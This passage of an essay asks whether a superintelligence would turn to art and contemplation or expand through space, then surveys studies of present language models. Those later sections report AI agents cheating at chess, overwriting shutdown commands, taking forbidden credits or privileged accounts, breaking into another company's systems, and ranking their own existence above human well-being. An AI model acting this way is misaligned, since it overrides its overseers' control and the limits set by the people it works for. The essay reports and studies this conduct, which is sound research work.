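These stories show what a mind devoted to art or thought might be like, but not that a real superintelligence would become one. One reason to think it would is that curiosity is useful. Suppose a mining machine can dig on only one of two asteroids. One contains ten tonnes of metal and the other none, but the machine doesn't know which. Choosing blindly would yield five tonnes on average, while a perfect survey would guarantee ten, so the survey is worth up to five tonnes to the machine. Knowing who discovered the asteroids is worth nothing to it, because that would not change where it digs.

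In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that agents will want many kinds of information because it helps them achieve their goals, but may not value knowledge for its own sake. Because learning takes time, storage and energy, an agent that cared about knowledge only as a means would stop learning once further facts made too little difference to its plans. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

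Curiosity can become a final goal, however, and in humans it seems to have done so. A child who explores learns things that are useful years later. No child could calculate that benefit, so natural selection made exploring enjoyable in itself. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do once technology had solved the world's practical problems, calls such a change from means to end "intrinsification".

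A superintelligence might not need curiosity as a shortcut, because it could estimate directly how much a piece of information would help. It would also have a reason to protect the final goals it already had. Curiosity would therefore be more likely to become a final goal early on, while the system was still learning and could not yet protect its goals. Its builders might also reward exploration on purpose.

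The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked out how they could do this. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), he describes an agent that stores what it has observed as compactly as it can, and receives a reward whenever it finds a shorter way to store it. If L is the number of bits it needs for the data, the reward is

$$r = L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}.$$

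Suppose the agent has seen 1,000 digits that look random. Storing them separately takes about 3.32 bits each, or 3,320 bits in total. It then discovers that they are the first 1,000 digits of pi, which a 400-bit program, for example, can produce. Its reward is the 2,920 bits saved. The next thousand digits of pi would earn it almost nothing, because it can already predict them. A thousand truly random digits would also earn it nothing, because they have no shorter description. The agent therefore looks for new patterns that it is just about able to learn.

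Schmidhuber uses this to explain both science and art. A physicist who discovers the law of gravity can replace a long record of falling apples with a short formula. An artist makes something that contains a pattern its audience has not yet noticed, such as a caricature that captures a face in a few lines. The theory leaves out much of what people value in art. Someone may return to a favourite song for decades without learning anything new about its structure. But it shows that builders could give a machine a drive that leads to discovery and invention.

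An agent with this drive would still have reason to travel to other stars. Its total reward from a fixed set of data cannot exceed the number of bits it first needed to encode that data. In the example, it can earn at most 3,320 bits from the digits. To keep earning rewards, it needs new data with new patterns. It could produce some itself by proving theorems or running simulations, but other stars would offer more data and more energy for studying it.

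Schmidhuber expects AIs to spread through space. In talks and essays, he has pointed out that the Earth receives only a tiny part of the Sun's energy, and predicted that self-copying robot factories will carry curious AIs across the galaxy and beyond. He also expects some AIs to remain fascinated by life on Earth, at least until they understand it. That would give people some protection, because the AIs would have a reason not to destroy what they were studying, but it might end once they had learned enough or made a recording detailed enough to study instead.

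### Boredom and the supply of interesting things

If a superintelligence can be bored, it may turn to art and science as the best sources of novelty. But it would not necessarily be capable of boredom. A machine that calculates pi will not tire of the task unless something in its design makes repetition unpleasant.

Even a mind that began with a capacity for boredom might remove it. *Deep Utopia* distinguishes the feeling of boredom from whether a life is actually interesting. Advanced technology could abolish the feeling, so that someone could watch the same wall with delight for a thousand years. Only an agent that valued variety itself, and not just relief from boredom, would have a reason to refuse this change.

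An agent of that kind might still run out of important things to discover. Bostrom observes that people make some of their most profound discoveries as small children, when they learn that objects and other people exist. Adults rarely learn anything that changes their understanding as much. Civilisations may face the same decline, since they can discover evolution or the structure of the atom only once. A superintelligence might discover the deepest truths quickly and then spend the rest of its existence on less important ones.

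The smaller ones would last a long time. Consider tunes of 100 notes, each chosen from 12 pitches, all with the same rhythm. There are

$$12^{100}\approx 8\times10^{107}$$

of them. Suppose a computer could try out one tune for every bit it erased, at the 10⁻⁸ kelvin of Sandberg and colleagues' more realistic design. The mass of the Sun, converted entirely into energy, would pay for about 2 × 10⁷⁸ tunes. All 2 × 10²¹ stars in the reachable universe would pay for about 4 × 10⁹⁹, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the total. Most of these tunes would be dull, and many would differ by a single note. Whether interesting things run out therefore depends largely on how different two works must be before the second counts as new.

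### Whether a wise mind would learn what to want

A more ambitious argument is that a superintelligence might choose contemplation because it was wiser than we are. People often change their minds about what matters as they learn more, and many philosophers think some of these changes are improvements. If there are facts about what is worth wanting, a mind far better than ours at discovering facts might discover those too. Aristotle thought contemplation was the highest activity open to humans and the one closest to the life of the gods, and a superintelligence might reach the same conclusion and act on it.

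Lem's story contains a version of this idea. Before the machines rebel, a professor warns that a sufficiently intelligent computer will be able to question every principle its makers have instilled in it, and Golem does so. It says it has no duties, feelings or pleasures, and asks what else it could be but "a philosopher on the attack". That does not follow, because a mind with no desires would have no reason to philosophise, or to do anything else. Golem became a philosopher because it was curious, and Lem had to give it that curiosity. The *Golem XIV* page on Lem's official website quotes him as saying that he did not share Golem's view that human emotions are superfluous.

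According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could value art or truth, but intelligence alone does not guarantee that it would. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine that plans superbly might lack the ability to grasp them. He warns against assuming that a superintelligence will have the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, contemplation and a taste for refined culture. It might be possible to build a machine with these values, but he thinks it would probably be easier to build one whose only goal is to calculate pi.

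A love of art or knowledge may still be common in the machines people actually build, because a system that learns from human writing may pick up some human tastes. That is one reason researchers are interested in what language models write about without human direction.

Even if a wise mind did discover what was worth wanting, that might give it a reason to expand rather than settle into contemplation. It might conclude that relieving suffering mattered more than art, and go looking for suffering on other worlds. Or it might decide that beauty and knowledge were so valuable that there should be as much of them as possible.

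### Whether an artist would stay at home

A superintelligence that did love art might want any of several things. One is to use galaxies as its material, which would require it to expand, because it could not work on a galaxy without sending something there. Golem jokes about an artist like this, a "Doctor Caelestis" who turns a nebula into a tuning fork to set the pitch for the whole cosmos.

How far a superintelligence would expand to make art depends on whether it wants to see the result. Light from the finished work could return from only about an eighth of the galaxies that the fastest probes could reach, so an artist that wanted to see its work would use only those. If it only wanted the work to exist, it would use every galaxy within reach. Even a modest work would need careful timing. To make two stars, one 10 light years away and the other 1,000, appear from home to go dark at the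 same moment, the artist would have to darken the farther one 990 years earlier.

An artist that wants as many works as possible would also expand, whatever it makes. Even a painter of miniatures, which each use little matter, could paint more of them if it had another star. It need not run out of possibilities, as the arithmetic of the tunes shows. If it counted only works that differed greatly from all the earlier ones, each new star would add less than the last, and even a small drawback to expansion might eventually stop it. An artist that kept expanding could be as destructive as a maker of paperclips, although its works might be much more beautiful.

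Only an artist that wants a single work might have little use for the stars. If it wants to write one string quartet and stops once the quartet meets a definite standard, a small computer and a source of power may be enough. But if the quartet has to be the best possible, the artist can never be sure it has finished. Like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, it could then use any number of stars to keep trying, unless it had at least a slight dislike of waste.

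The artist might also need to study distant things. A quartet meant to move every kind of mind would require some knowledge of other minds, and a faithful portrait of a distant galaxy would require a good view of it. Large telescopes near home could provide some of this information, and a few probes could provide more, without taking the galaxy apart.

Protecting its work could take the artist further from home. An artist that wants the work to last, not just to be finished, must plan for the death of the Sun and for accidents before then. The score of a quartet weighs almost nothing, so the artist could send copies to a million stars, each with a small machine to repair it, without altering the stars. It would need to control the stars only if it feared that somebody would hunt down every copy.

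## Keeping control of distant probes, and whether one expander is enough

If a machine repairing a musical score near another star met something its sender did not foresee, it would have to wait more than eight years for an answer from home, even at the nearest star. The sender must therefore make the machine intelligent enough to make decisions and skilled enough to build whatever it needs. A superintelligence that wanted the resources of other stars might still hesitate to launch such a machine, because a copy could come to want something else and become a rival.

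### Why a ruler might keep everyone at home

Suppose a probe in the nearest large galaxy turns against the superintelligence that sent it. The news takes 2.5 million years to reach home, and a force that leaves at once at 80 per cent of light speed takes another 3.1 million years to arrive. That gives the probe 5.6 million years to prepare. The machines that Armstrong and Sandberg describe take a planet apart in about three decades, and probes at a tenth of light speed could cross a large galaxy in one or two million years, so the rebel probe would probably control the whole galaxy before the force arrived.

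*Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*, a post from a website for people who invent fictional worlds, describes a hypothetical "Ruler", a superintelligence in charge of the civilisation that built it. The Ruler could make its agents less intelligent than itself, but its own existence shows that human-level minds can build a superintelligence. Agents simple enough to be safe might be too simple to run a solar system. The Ruler also could not fully trust their messages. Encryption might prevent tampering, but an enemy could still jam the signals and leave a local governor to decide alone. In return for these risks, the Ruler would gain almost nothing for perhaps hundreds of millions of years. The writer concludes that it would stay within the region it could watch directly and prevent everybody else from leaving.

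The economist Robin Hanson has made a similar argument about governments. A central government that wanted to stay in control would forbid colonisation, because colonists beyond its reach could change, multiply and come back as competitors. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that what our descendants do in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they coordinate weakly, no one will be able to enforce such a ban.

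Fear of rebellion would mainly restrain a ruler that is already nearly satisfied, as with the gamble of one star for a billion. Such a ruler also has the least to gain from expanding. It could still keep its home star after a rebellion abroad, unless the rebels came back.

### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

In the early 1980s, scientists disputing whether intelligent aliens exist also argued about disobedient copies of self-replicating probes. In work published in 1980 and translated into Catalan as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler, 1981), the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a species could explore the whole galaxy within 300 million years by launching a few such probes with the rockets of the time. He also considered whether a species might hold back from launching them because an imperfect copy could lack the part of the program that keeps it obedient.

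Tipler saw three ways around the problem. The builders could make the controlling part so integral to the program that a copy without it would not work. They could have the probes found colonies of the builders' own species, which would destroy any probe that got out of hand. Or they might not mind losing control. Tipler thought an intelligent machine would be a person made of metal, and that a species that had extended rights to more and more of its own members might accept such machines as its heirs and leave them free. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, calls them our "mind children" and adds that our biological descendants will also change until they are no longer *Homo sapiens*.

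The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman took the other side. Sagan feared that self-replicating machines would run amok, according to *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (Ellery, 2022). A one-tonne machine and its copies would outweigh all the stars in the Milky Way combined after about 127 doublings. They would have to travel to reach raw material, so the speed of light would slow their growth but not stop it.

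Sagan and Newman also argued in 1983 that violent civilisations destroy themselves soon after they invent weapons powerful enough to do it. In their view, the survivors have learned to live with others in mutual respect, so the societies that last long enough to colonise the galaxy are "precisely those least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism" (quoted in Hanson 1998, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*).

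This would not apply to a superintelligence that never had equals, because it would have survived without learning to respect anybody. Settling empty systems need not be aggressive, and Tipler suggested that species could agree to leave inhabited ones alone. Sagan and Newman accepted that the peaceful adaptation they described would have to hold, with very high precision, for every state and every individual.

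Two of Tipler's answers to the problem of controlling distant probes suit a superintelligence poorly. One treats the probes as the sender's heirs, but a superintelligence that wants paperclips would take no comfort in heirs that make something else. The other has colonies police the probes, but the colonies would be just as far from home, so the sender would have to trust them instead of the probes. His idea of making obedience inseparable from the rest of the program is more promising, provided that the program is copied accurately.

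### How well a goal survives copying

Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that the probes would eventually cannibalise each other. Their letter appeared in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of replies to Tipler in Physics Today in 1982. They argued that another probe is a richer source of parts than an asteroid, and that the mechanism by which probes recognise each other would sooner or later fail. They also argued that infallible self-repair would take infinite energy.

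Copying does not have to be infallible, however. Suppose that a probe's program is a trillion bits long, and that each bit has a one in a billion chance of going wrong when the probe makes a copy. A single copy would contain about a thousand errors. Now suppose that the probe carries seven versions of the program and takes a majority vote on each bit. A bit comes out wrong only if at least four of the seven versions have it wrong, which has a probability of about

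$$35\times(10^{-9})^4 = 3.5\times10^{-35}.$$

The chance of any error in a copy is then about 3.5 × 10⁻²³. If the probes made one copy for each of the 2 × 10²¹ stars in the reachable universe, the chance of at least one error among all the copies would be about 7 per cent. This assumes that errors in the seven versions are independent, but a flaw in the original design would appear in all of them.

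Ellery describes another safeguard, modelled on living cells. The ends of a cell's chromosomes shorten each time it divides, and after a certain number of divisions the cell stops dividing. A probe could carry a similar counter that destroyed its memory after a set number of generations. Ellery estimates that colonising the galaxy would take 24 generations. If every probe made three copies, the last generation would have about 280 billion members, so probes under a strict limit could still finish the job. Cancer cells sometimes escape their limit, and an intelligent probe that wanted to keep copying itself would have a reason to remove the counter. Ellery thinks several layers of protection would be necessary.

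Even perfect copies can become rivals if their goal refers to themselves. Two copies that each want to own as many paperclips as possible would compete for them, but if both just want as many paperclips as possible to exist, they have no reason to fight. A careful sender would give its probes that shared goal. The copies could still disagree about what to do, since they would observe and learn different things over millions of years.

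Copies might also lose interest in expanding. Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, models colonies that switch between expansion and stagnation. Let g be the rate at which an expanding colony founds new ones, and q the rate at which it stops expanding. Let d be the rate at which stagnant colonies die, and w the rate at which they start expanding again. If expanding colonies never die, Gros's equations imply that the expansion fades out when

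$$g<q\,\frac{d}{d+w}.$$

The fraction is the chance that a stagnant colony dies before it starts expanding again. For example, if an expanding colony founds a new one every 10,000 years and loses interest after 5,000 years on average, expansion fades only if more than half of the stagnant colonies die first. Machines that can lie dormant almost indefinitely would rarely die, so occasional loss of interest would slow their expansion but not stop it.

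Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches also reduce the problem, because every star is only about two stages of copying from the sender. If each stage has a one in a thousand chance of changing a probe's aims, 0.2 per cent of the probes have changed after two stages, compared with about 95 per cent after the 3,000 stages of a long chain of short hops. Armstrong and Sandberg also suggest that one decision-maker could permanently fix the probes' aims before launch.

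If one in a thousand of the first probes to reach the 762 million galaxies had changed, about 760,000 galaxies would start out under the control of rebels. But these rebels would find most of the surrounding galaxies already occupied by loyal probes, or about to be, whereas a rebel at the front of a slow chain would have unoccupied galaxies ahead of it.

### Disasters that spread at light speed

Even loyal colonies could be dangerous if one of them triggered vacuum decay. Space may be a false vacuum, in which case a sufficiently violent event might tip a small region into a lower energy state. That region would grow at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, and nobody outside could see it coming. Physicists do not know whether vacuum decay is possible, or whether any machine could trigger it.

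Toby Ord has pointed out that if such a disaster is possible, settling more systems creates more opportunities for it. Suppose the people or machines in one system have a one in 100 billion chance per century of triggering it. That system alone could expect to last 10 trillion years. With 100 billion such systems in the galaxy, the chance that at least one triggers it in the first century is about 63 per cent.

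The multiplication assumes that each system takes its own risks. If every colony ran the same program and that program refused to do dangerous experiments, adding colonies would add little risk. A superintelligence could also send out machines that collected energy but lacked the ability or the freedom to build anything so violent. Both measures require control over the colonies and machines, which is difficult to keep at a distance.

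The expansion of space also limits how far a disaster can spread. One that began here today could never spread beyond the reachable universe, and one that began more than about 150 billion years from now could not leave its own group of galaxies. An agent that wants something to survive somewhere therefore has a reason to spread as far as possible, while one that cares only about its home has a reason to keep others from settling within reach of it.

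War might spread in a similar way. Drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, the philosopher Émile Torres argued in Nautilus that colonising space could raise the chance of human annihilation, because descendants on different worlds would diverge and no government could keep the peace between them across such distances. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture largely flawed. Torres's argument is weaker for copies of one machine with one impersonal goal than for separate species, which is another reason accurate copying matters.

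### Why one launch can be enough

These dangers might persuade most agents to stay at home, but the usual reply is that only one civilisation has to send out probes, which would then spread on their own. Tipler developed this argument from earlier work by the astronomer Michael Hart, and Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) summarises it. The same argument applies to groups within a civilisation. If 1,000 groups could each launch a probe, and each had a one in a million chance of doing so in any year, the first launch would come after about 1,000 years on average.

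The radio astronomer Frank Drake thought Tipler was too ready "to assume the possible to be the inevitable". In a letter to Physics Today, he estimated that a mission at a tenth of light speed would take 10²² joules, as much energy as the United States then produced in a century. He thought a civilisation would rather build cities on its oceans and turn its polar regions into gardens. A civilisation with a Dyson swarm could launch the mission and still do these things, because the Sun gives off 10²² joules in less than a thirty-thousandth of a second. Drake's point about motive still holds, because the civilisation would also have to want to launch the mission.

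Armstrong and Sandberg list five motives, and a superintelligence without rivals at home would share only some of them.

| Motive | Who might have it | Would a superintelligence without rivals at home share it? |
|---|---|---|
| To colonise | Space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and utilitarians who want to spread value | Only if its goal needs the resources |
| To escape | Criminals or an oppressed minority | No |
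| To stop others from colonising or escaping | The dominant group | Only if somebody at home could still launch |
| To survive disasters | A civilisation near a possible supernova, or one that fears civil war | Yes, for natural disasters |
| To take the universe before others do | A civilisation that suspects others exist | Yes, if it suspects this too |

Escape is possible because space is expanding. A small group could head for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that nobody could catch it by the time the dominant group worked out its direction. Armstrong and Sandberg think the best way to prevent this is to get there first by placing "police probes" in most of the universe. These probes could stay hidden and use almost no resources. Even a civilisation that preferred an empty universe might therefore occupy all of it to stop others from escaping.

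The last motive works the same way between civilisations. A civilisation might be happy to leave the universe alone, but might fear that another will take the universe's resources and use them against it. Each knows that the others can reason like this. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that it is safest to move first, since this takes so little. Olson applies a version of this argument to groups on Earth, claiming that opponents of expansion must themselves expand.

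Police probes have the weakness the Ruler feared. To stop a determined settler, a probe would need weapons, industry and the judgement to decide who counts as a settler, so it would be as dangerous as any other probe if its aims changed. Whether to send one depends on whether a hostile launch by somebody else is more likely than a rebellion by one's own police. A superintelligence that controlled every launcher around its star, and saw no sign of anyone further away, might reasonably decide that the police were the greater danger.

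### What competition rewards

When several agents can launch probes, even a modest difference in speed matters. In Olson's race to the nearest large galaxy, probes that are one percentage point faster arrive about 100,000 years earlier, which he thinks could be long enough to capture the whole galaxy. A group that has already launched can therefore still lose to anyone who launches slightly faster probes within the next 100,000 years.

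Olson infers that such a group would want nobody else ever to launch. It would have a motive to attack its competitors before its own launch, and then to stop the people it left behind from following. His worst case is a cult that leaves a "poison pill" for the rest of humanity. Rival superintelligences might reason in the same way, but the closer the first probes come to light speed, the less their senders have to fear from later ones. On this trip, a faster probe could gain at most about 25,000 years on one travelling at 99 per cent of light speed, and only about 2,500 years on one travelling at 99.9 per cent.

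Hanson's 1998 paper describes what competition might do over many generations. He assumes that colonists vary in their aims, that nobody can enforce property rights in empty systems, and that each system goes to whoever arrives first. If a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the trip, the number of successful colonies it founds in empty territory is

$$G=\frac{N}{A}.$$

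Hanson finds that G falls to 1 at the very front of the wave. Suppose that each trip covers 10 light years in 20 years and that one seed in 1,000 survives. A patient colony waits 100 years, launches 10,000 seeds and founds ten new colonies. A hasty one launches only 1,000 seeds after 70 years and founds one. The patient line advances 10 light years every 120 years, and the hasty line does so every 90. After 10,000 years the hasty line is about 1,110 light years from home and the patient one about 830. The colonists at the front are therefore those who launch as soon as they can replace themselves, even though the patient ones have far more descendants.

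Such colonists would also put great effort into making seeds durable. If only one seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving the danger per light year raises the odds to one in a million, and halving it again raises them to one in a thousand. The colonists would have no time for slow projects. Hanson expects them to leave large amounts of material unused and any stragglers to hurry after the front. After enough generations, the front would consist of those who wanted to keep moving, whatever the first colonists wanted.

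Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this takes many generations of colonies, which their direct launches avoid. Two stages of copying leave almost no opportunity for selection, so the original sender's aims can survive. The reply works for galaxies within reach of direct launches. But hopping probes can get further than coasting ones launched at the same speed, so Hanson's colonists might still take the most distant galaxies.

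A civilisation can also expand fast without giving up everything else it values. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) compares two hypothetical neighbouring civilisations. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into homes for large numbers of happy people, while the Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the Locusts' advantage could be very small. If the Eudaimonians used 1 per cent of their star's power to launch probes and the rest to support happy lives, launching would take 25 days instead of six hours. They would lose badly only if they put off launching until they had finished building at home, or sent slower probes.

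A singleton does not have to race. It can spend a million years improving its probes, or send none, because nobody nearby will take the galaxies in the meantime. To stay at home for good, it would have to prevent every launch until the expansion of space had put the other galaxies out of reach, about 150 billion years from now. It would have an even chance of succeeding only if its risk of failing to stop a launch averaged less than about one in 200 billion per year. A later failure would do less damage, since fewer galaxies would still be within reach.

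## What present AI systems show about the aims of later ones

A superintelligence that rules and keeps everyone at home would have different goals from one that races rivals to the next galaxy, so a forecast has to predict the goals of a machine that does not exist yet. Bostrom suggests predicting them from the designers' intentions, from the motives a machine inherits if it is copied from a human brain, and from the instrumental reasons that apply to almost any goal. He warns that copying a brain, or enhancing the copy later, could easily corrupt the inherited motives.

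Today's leading systems are language models, not copies of brains. They learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and post-training then turns them into assistants with a particular character. Their inheritance from humans is therefore looser than the kind Bostrom describes, because it comes from what people wrote rather than from how brains work.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) used a survey of basic beliefs about the world to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model rated the world about as good, safe and alive as a sample of 5,171 adults did. Afterwards, it rated the world lower on all three. Human writing had apparently given the model a roughly human outlook, which post-training then changed, probably without anyone at Meta intending it. The researchers compared only one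 pair of models, so they could not tell which part of the training was responsible.

### Conversations that drift towards bliss

The AI company Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes an experiment in which researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they could do as they liked. In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages. In a set of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, on average 96 times. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor, because conversations tend to end up in it,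 and says it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way.

The copies' blissful conversations are weak evidence that a superintelligence would choose contemplation. The copies could only write to each other and had nothing to acquire, so their choice of topic tells us little about what a mind would do with a galaxy. When the researchers allowed them to end the conversation, the copies did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching any bliss. If they had wanted to reach that state, they would have had a reason to continue.

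The drift also occurred when the model was not idle. It appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, where the model had a task or role to perform, sometimes a harmful one.

Feedback is a likely explanation for why conversations between copies of a model can end in bliss. The interviewer in *Claude Finds God*, a conversation with Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, also describes the state this way. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports a version of this idea in which each copy returns the other's warmth in a slightly stronger form. If every reply were 10 per cent more effusive than the last, the tone would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies. The conversation could therefore end in bliss even if neither copy were aiming for it.

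The subject matter may have a similar cause. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT, Claude and Gemini models had to keep attending to their own processing. The models reliably began to claim they were having experiences, and newer and larger models did so more strongly. Two copies of a model with only each other to discuss are in much the same position.

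Ko and Geiping found that other models have their own end states. They had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. The debates started out alike, but each model then drifted towards its own style, even when the copies had no side to defend. When two different models debated, they moved towards each other's styles, but Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

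Lopez-Sola and colleagues looked for the bliss state in 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached it. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. One weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged which conversations counted, but the result suggests that the state occurs in models from more than one company, though not in all language models.

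Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4's preferences by offering it pairs of tasks and letting it carry out one from each pair. The model rated 87.2 per cent of the harmful tasks below doing nothing, compared with 7.9 per cent of the beneficial ones, which suggests that designers can instil at least some of the preferences they intend. Its favourite tasks included writing a short philosophical poem and inventing a deep-sea creature, but also writing a guide to building a cheap water filter. It had no consistent preference for any type of task, so it would be hard to predict from these results that a later system would choose to make art.

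### A consistent ranking is not yet a goal

A model could have many likes and dislikes without any overall order to them. To look for one, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They put each question in both orders and repeated it, because a model may lean towards whichever option comes first. They then gave every outcome x an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the formula

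$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

matched how often the model preferred x to y. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages differ by exactly the amount under the fraction line, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models made choices that fitted a single scale of preference more closely. One measure is how often a model's preferences among three outcomes form a circle, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would do this in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are circles. The largest models' choices did it in fewer than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that do not merely reflect their training text. They also report that some models valued their own existence above human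 well-being, which their makers presumably did not intend.

However, consistency is easy to achieve, because any procedure that gives each outcome a single score will produce choices without circles, as ranking cities by temperature does. A model might score the descriptions by how pleasant they sound, and that score need not influence what it does when it has tools and a task. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on the models' stated preferences. Lopez-Sola and colleagues caution that such answers depend on wording, and that nobody has established whether they reflect anything that guides behaviour elsewhere. In their study, telling a model that it was a tax accountant moved its answers towards a more human-centred view of nature. The ranking may therefore depend on the model's persona at the time.

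Training can also teach a model what to say about itself. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on a later Claude model, argues that the model appears to have learned to give approved answers when researchers ask about its states. Such training makes reassuring answers less informative, but it would not explain why some models ranked themselves above people, since no company would approve that answer.

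Even a ranking that did guide action would not settle whether an agent would expand. An agent whose goal is R, the amount of resources it has, and an agent whose goal is R/(R + 1) rank all certain outcomes the same way, because both prefer more resources to fewer. Their choices can differ only when they involve gambles, like the earlier one of a star for a billion.

### Taking what a task requires

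Omohundro's imaginary chess robot stole resources to win. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reports that some real AI agents playing against the powerful chess program Stockfish occasionally cheated by altering the board in their own favour, especially after researchers told them that normal play could not win. In another test, models were told to shut down while working through maths problems, and sometimes overwrote the shutdown command even when explicitly told not to. Later analysis, reviewed in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), suggests that ambiguous instructions explain much of this resistance.

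Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid that problem. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In others, the agent can disable a shutdown or use somebody else's privileged account. Each model did every task three times under each of eight sets of conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

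| Conditions | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, with the official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, but with success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules left vague | 6.7% |
| Allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Allowed but useless for the task | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, with the official route blocked | 17.6% |

The last two rows matter most. A system that wanted credits or continued operation for their own sake would have had reason to take them even when they did not help with the task, particularly when it was allowed to. Almost none did, but the rate rose about ninefold when only the shortcut could finish the task. The models therefore seem to have treated credits and continued operation as means to finishing it. That fits the instrumental part of the case for expansion, although the task had a definite end.

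One model, GLM-5.1, was still 500 credits short after trying the permitted savings, and moved exactly 500 from the other team. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut, while two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the shortcuts taken. In a small follow-up, those two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. The count fell to 4 with a reminder of the policy, and also to 4 with an approved way to report the obstacle.

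These were short tasks in a sandbox, but agents have also taken unauthorised actions outside one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. The incident shows that agents may go far beyond their assignment for a narrow purpose, but it leaves open whether these agents would have kept acquiring computers once they understood the scorer.

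### Asking models about the cosmos

A few tests address superintelligence and space directly. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether models can be persuaded to side with Bostrom's cosmic host, the powerful agents elsewhere whose norms he thinks a superintelligence should perhaps respect. (ECL is a form of acausal cooperation, and ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Language models wrote 30 scenarios for the study, based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each, the tested model chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and the host's presumed preferences.

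Without further guidance, Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 18 per cent of its answers, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for the two Claude Opus models and 0 to 11 per cent for the GPT models. Claude mostly favoured human welfare, and GPT mostly favoured reducing suffering. The author then added a "constitution", a statement of principles written as if the host were 90 per cent likely to exist. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project page, explains that such documents came from a simulated parliament of six delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and a representative of the host. With this constitution in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's share rose by 17 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's rose by 3.

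Most of these figures come from three runs of each scenario, or 90 answers. If the answers to one scenario change in all three runs, the total moves by 3.3 points, so the change in Claude may be due to chance, while Gemini's amounts to about 15 answers. Gemini moved further, by 25 points, with a constitution that left out aliens and simulations and kept only the reasoning about how similar agents should choose. The author takes this as a sign that Gemini was following the argument and not just reacting to cosmic vocabulary. But this constitution also dropped a strict rule against allowing severe suffering, and that rule had counted against the host in some scenarios.

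These leanings change from one version of a model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 chose human welfare about 20 percentage points less often than Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was noticeably less inclined towards the host than Gemini 3 Pro. If one update can change the answers this much, those answers are weak evidence about the aims of a superintelligence many updates away.

The author also had copies of a model discuss Bostrom's idea with each other at length. The copies tended to recommend restraint: not broadcasting, not expanding aggressively, and developing inwardly before reaching outward. Gemini's main reason was that a conspicuous civilisation might attract an attack. This reason would no longer apply to a superintelligence that found no hostile neighbours. In another run, with Bostrom's whole paper in its prompt, Gemini suggested building a superintelligence with satiable goals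 that do not require expansion. The paper emphasises satiable goals, so Gemini may only have been repeating what was in its prompt.

Some models could not hold a position. Claude Opus 4.1, told to be slightly sympathetic to the host, had given in to its critic by about turn 24. Two copies of Claude Opus 3 began using the familiar blissful language, then abruptly rejected it as inflated and returned to technical matters.

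### Results that would tell open-ended goals from bounded ones

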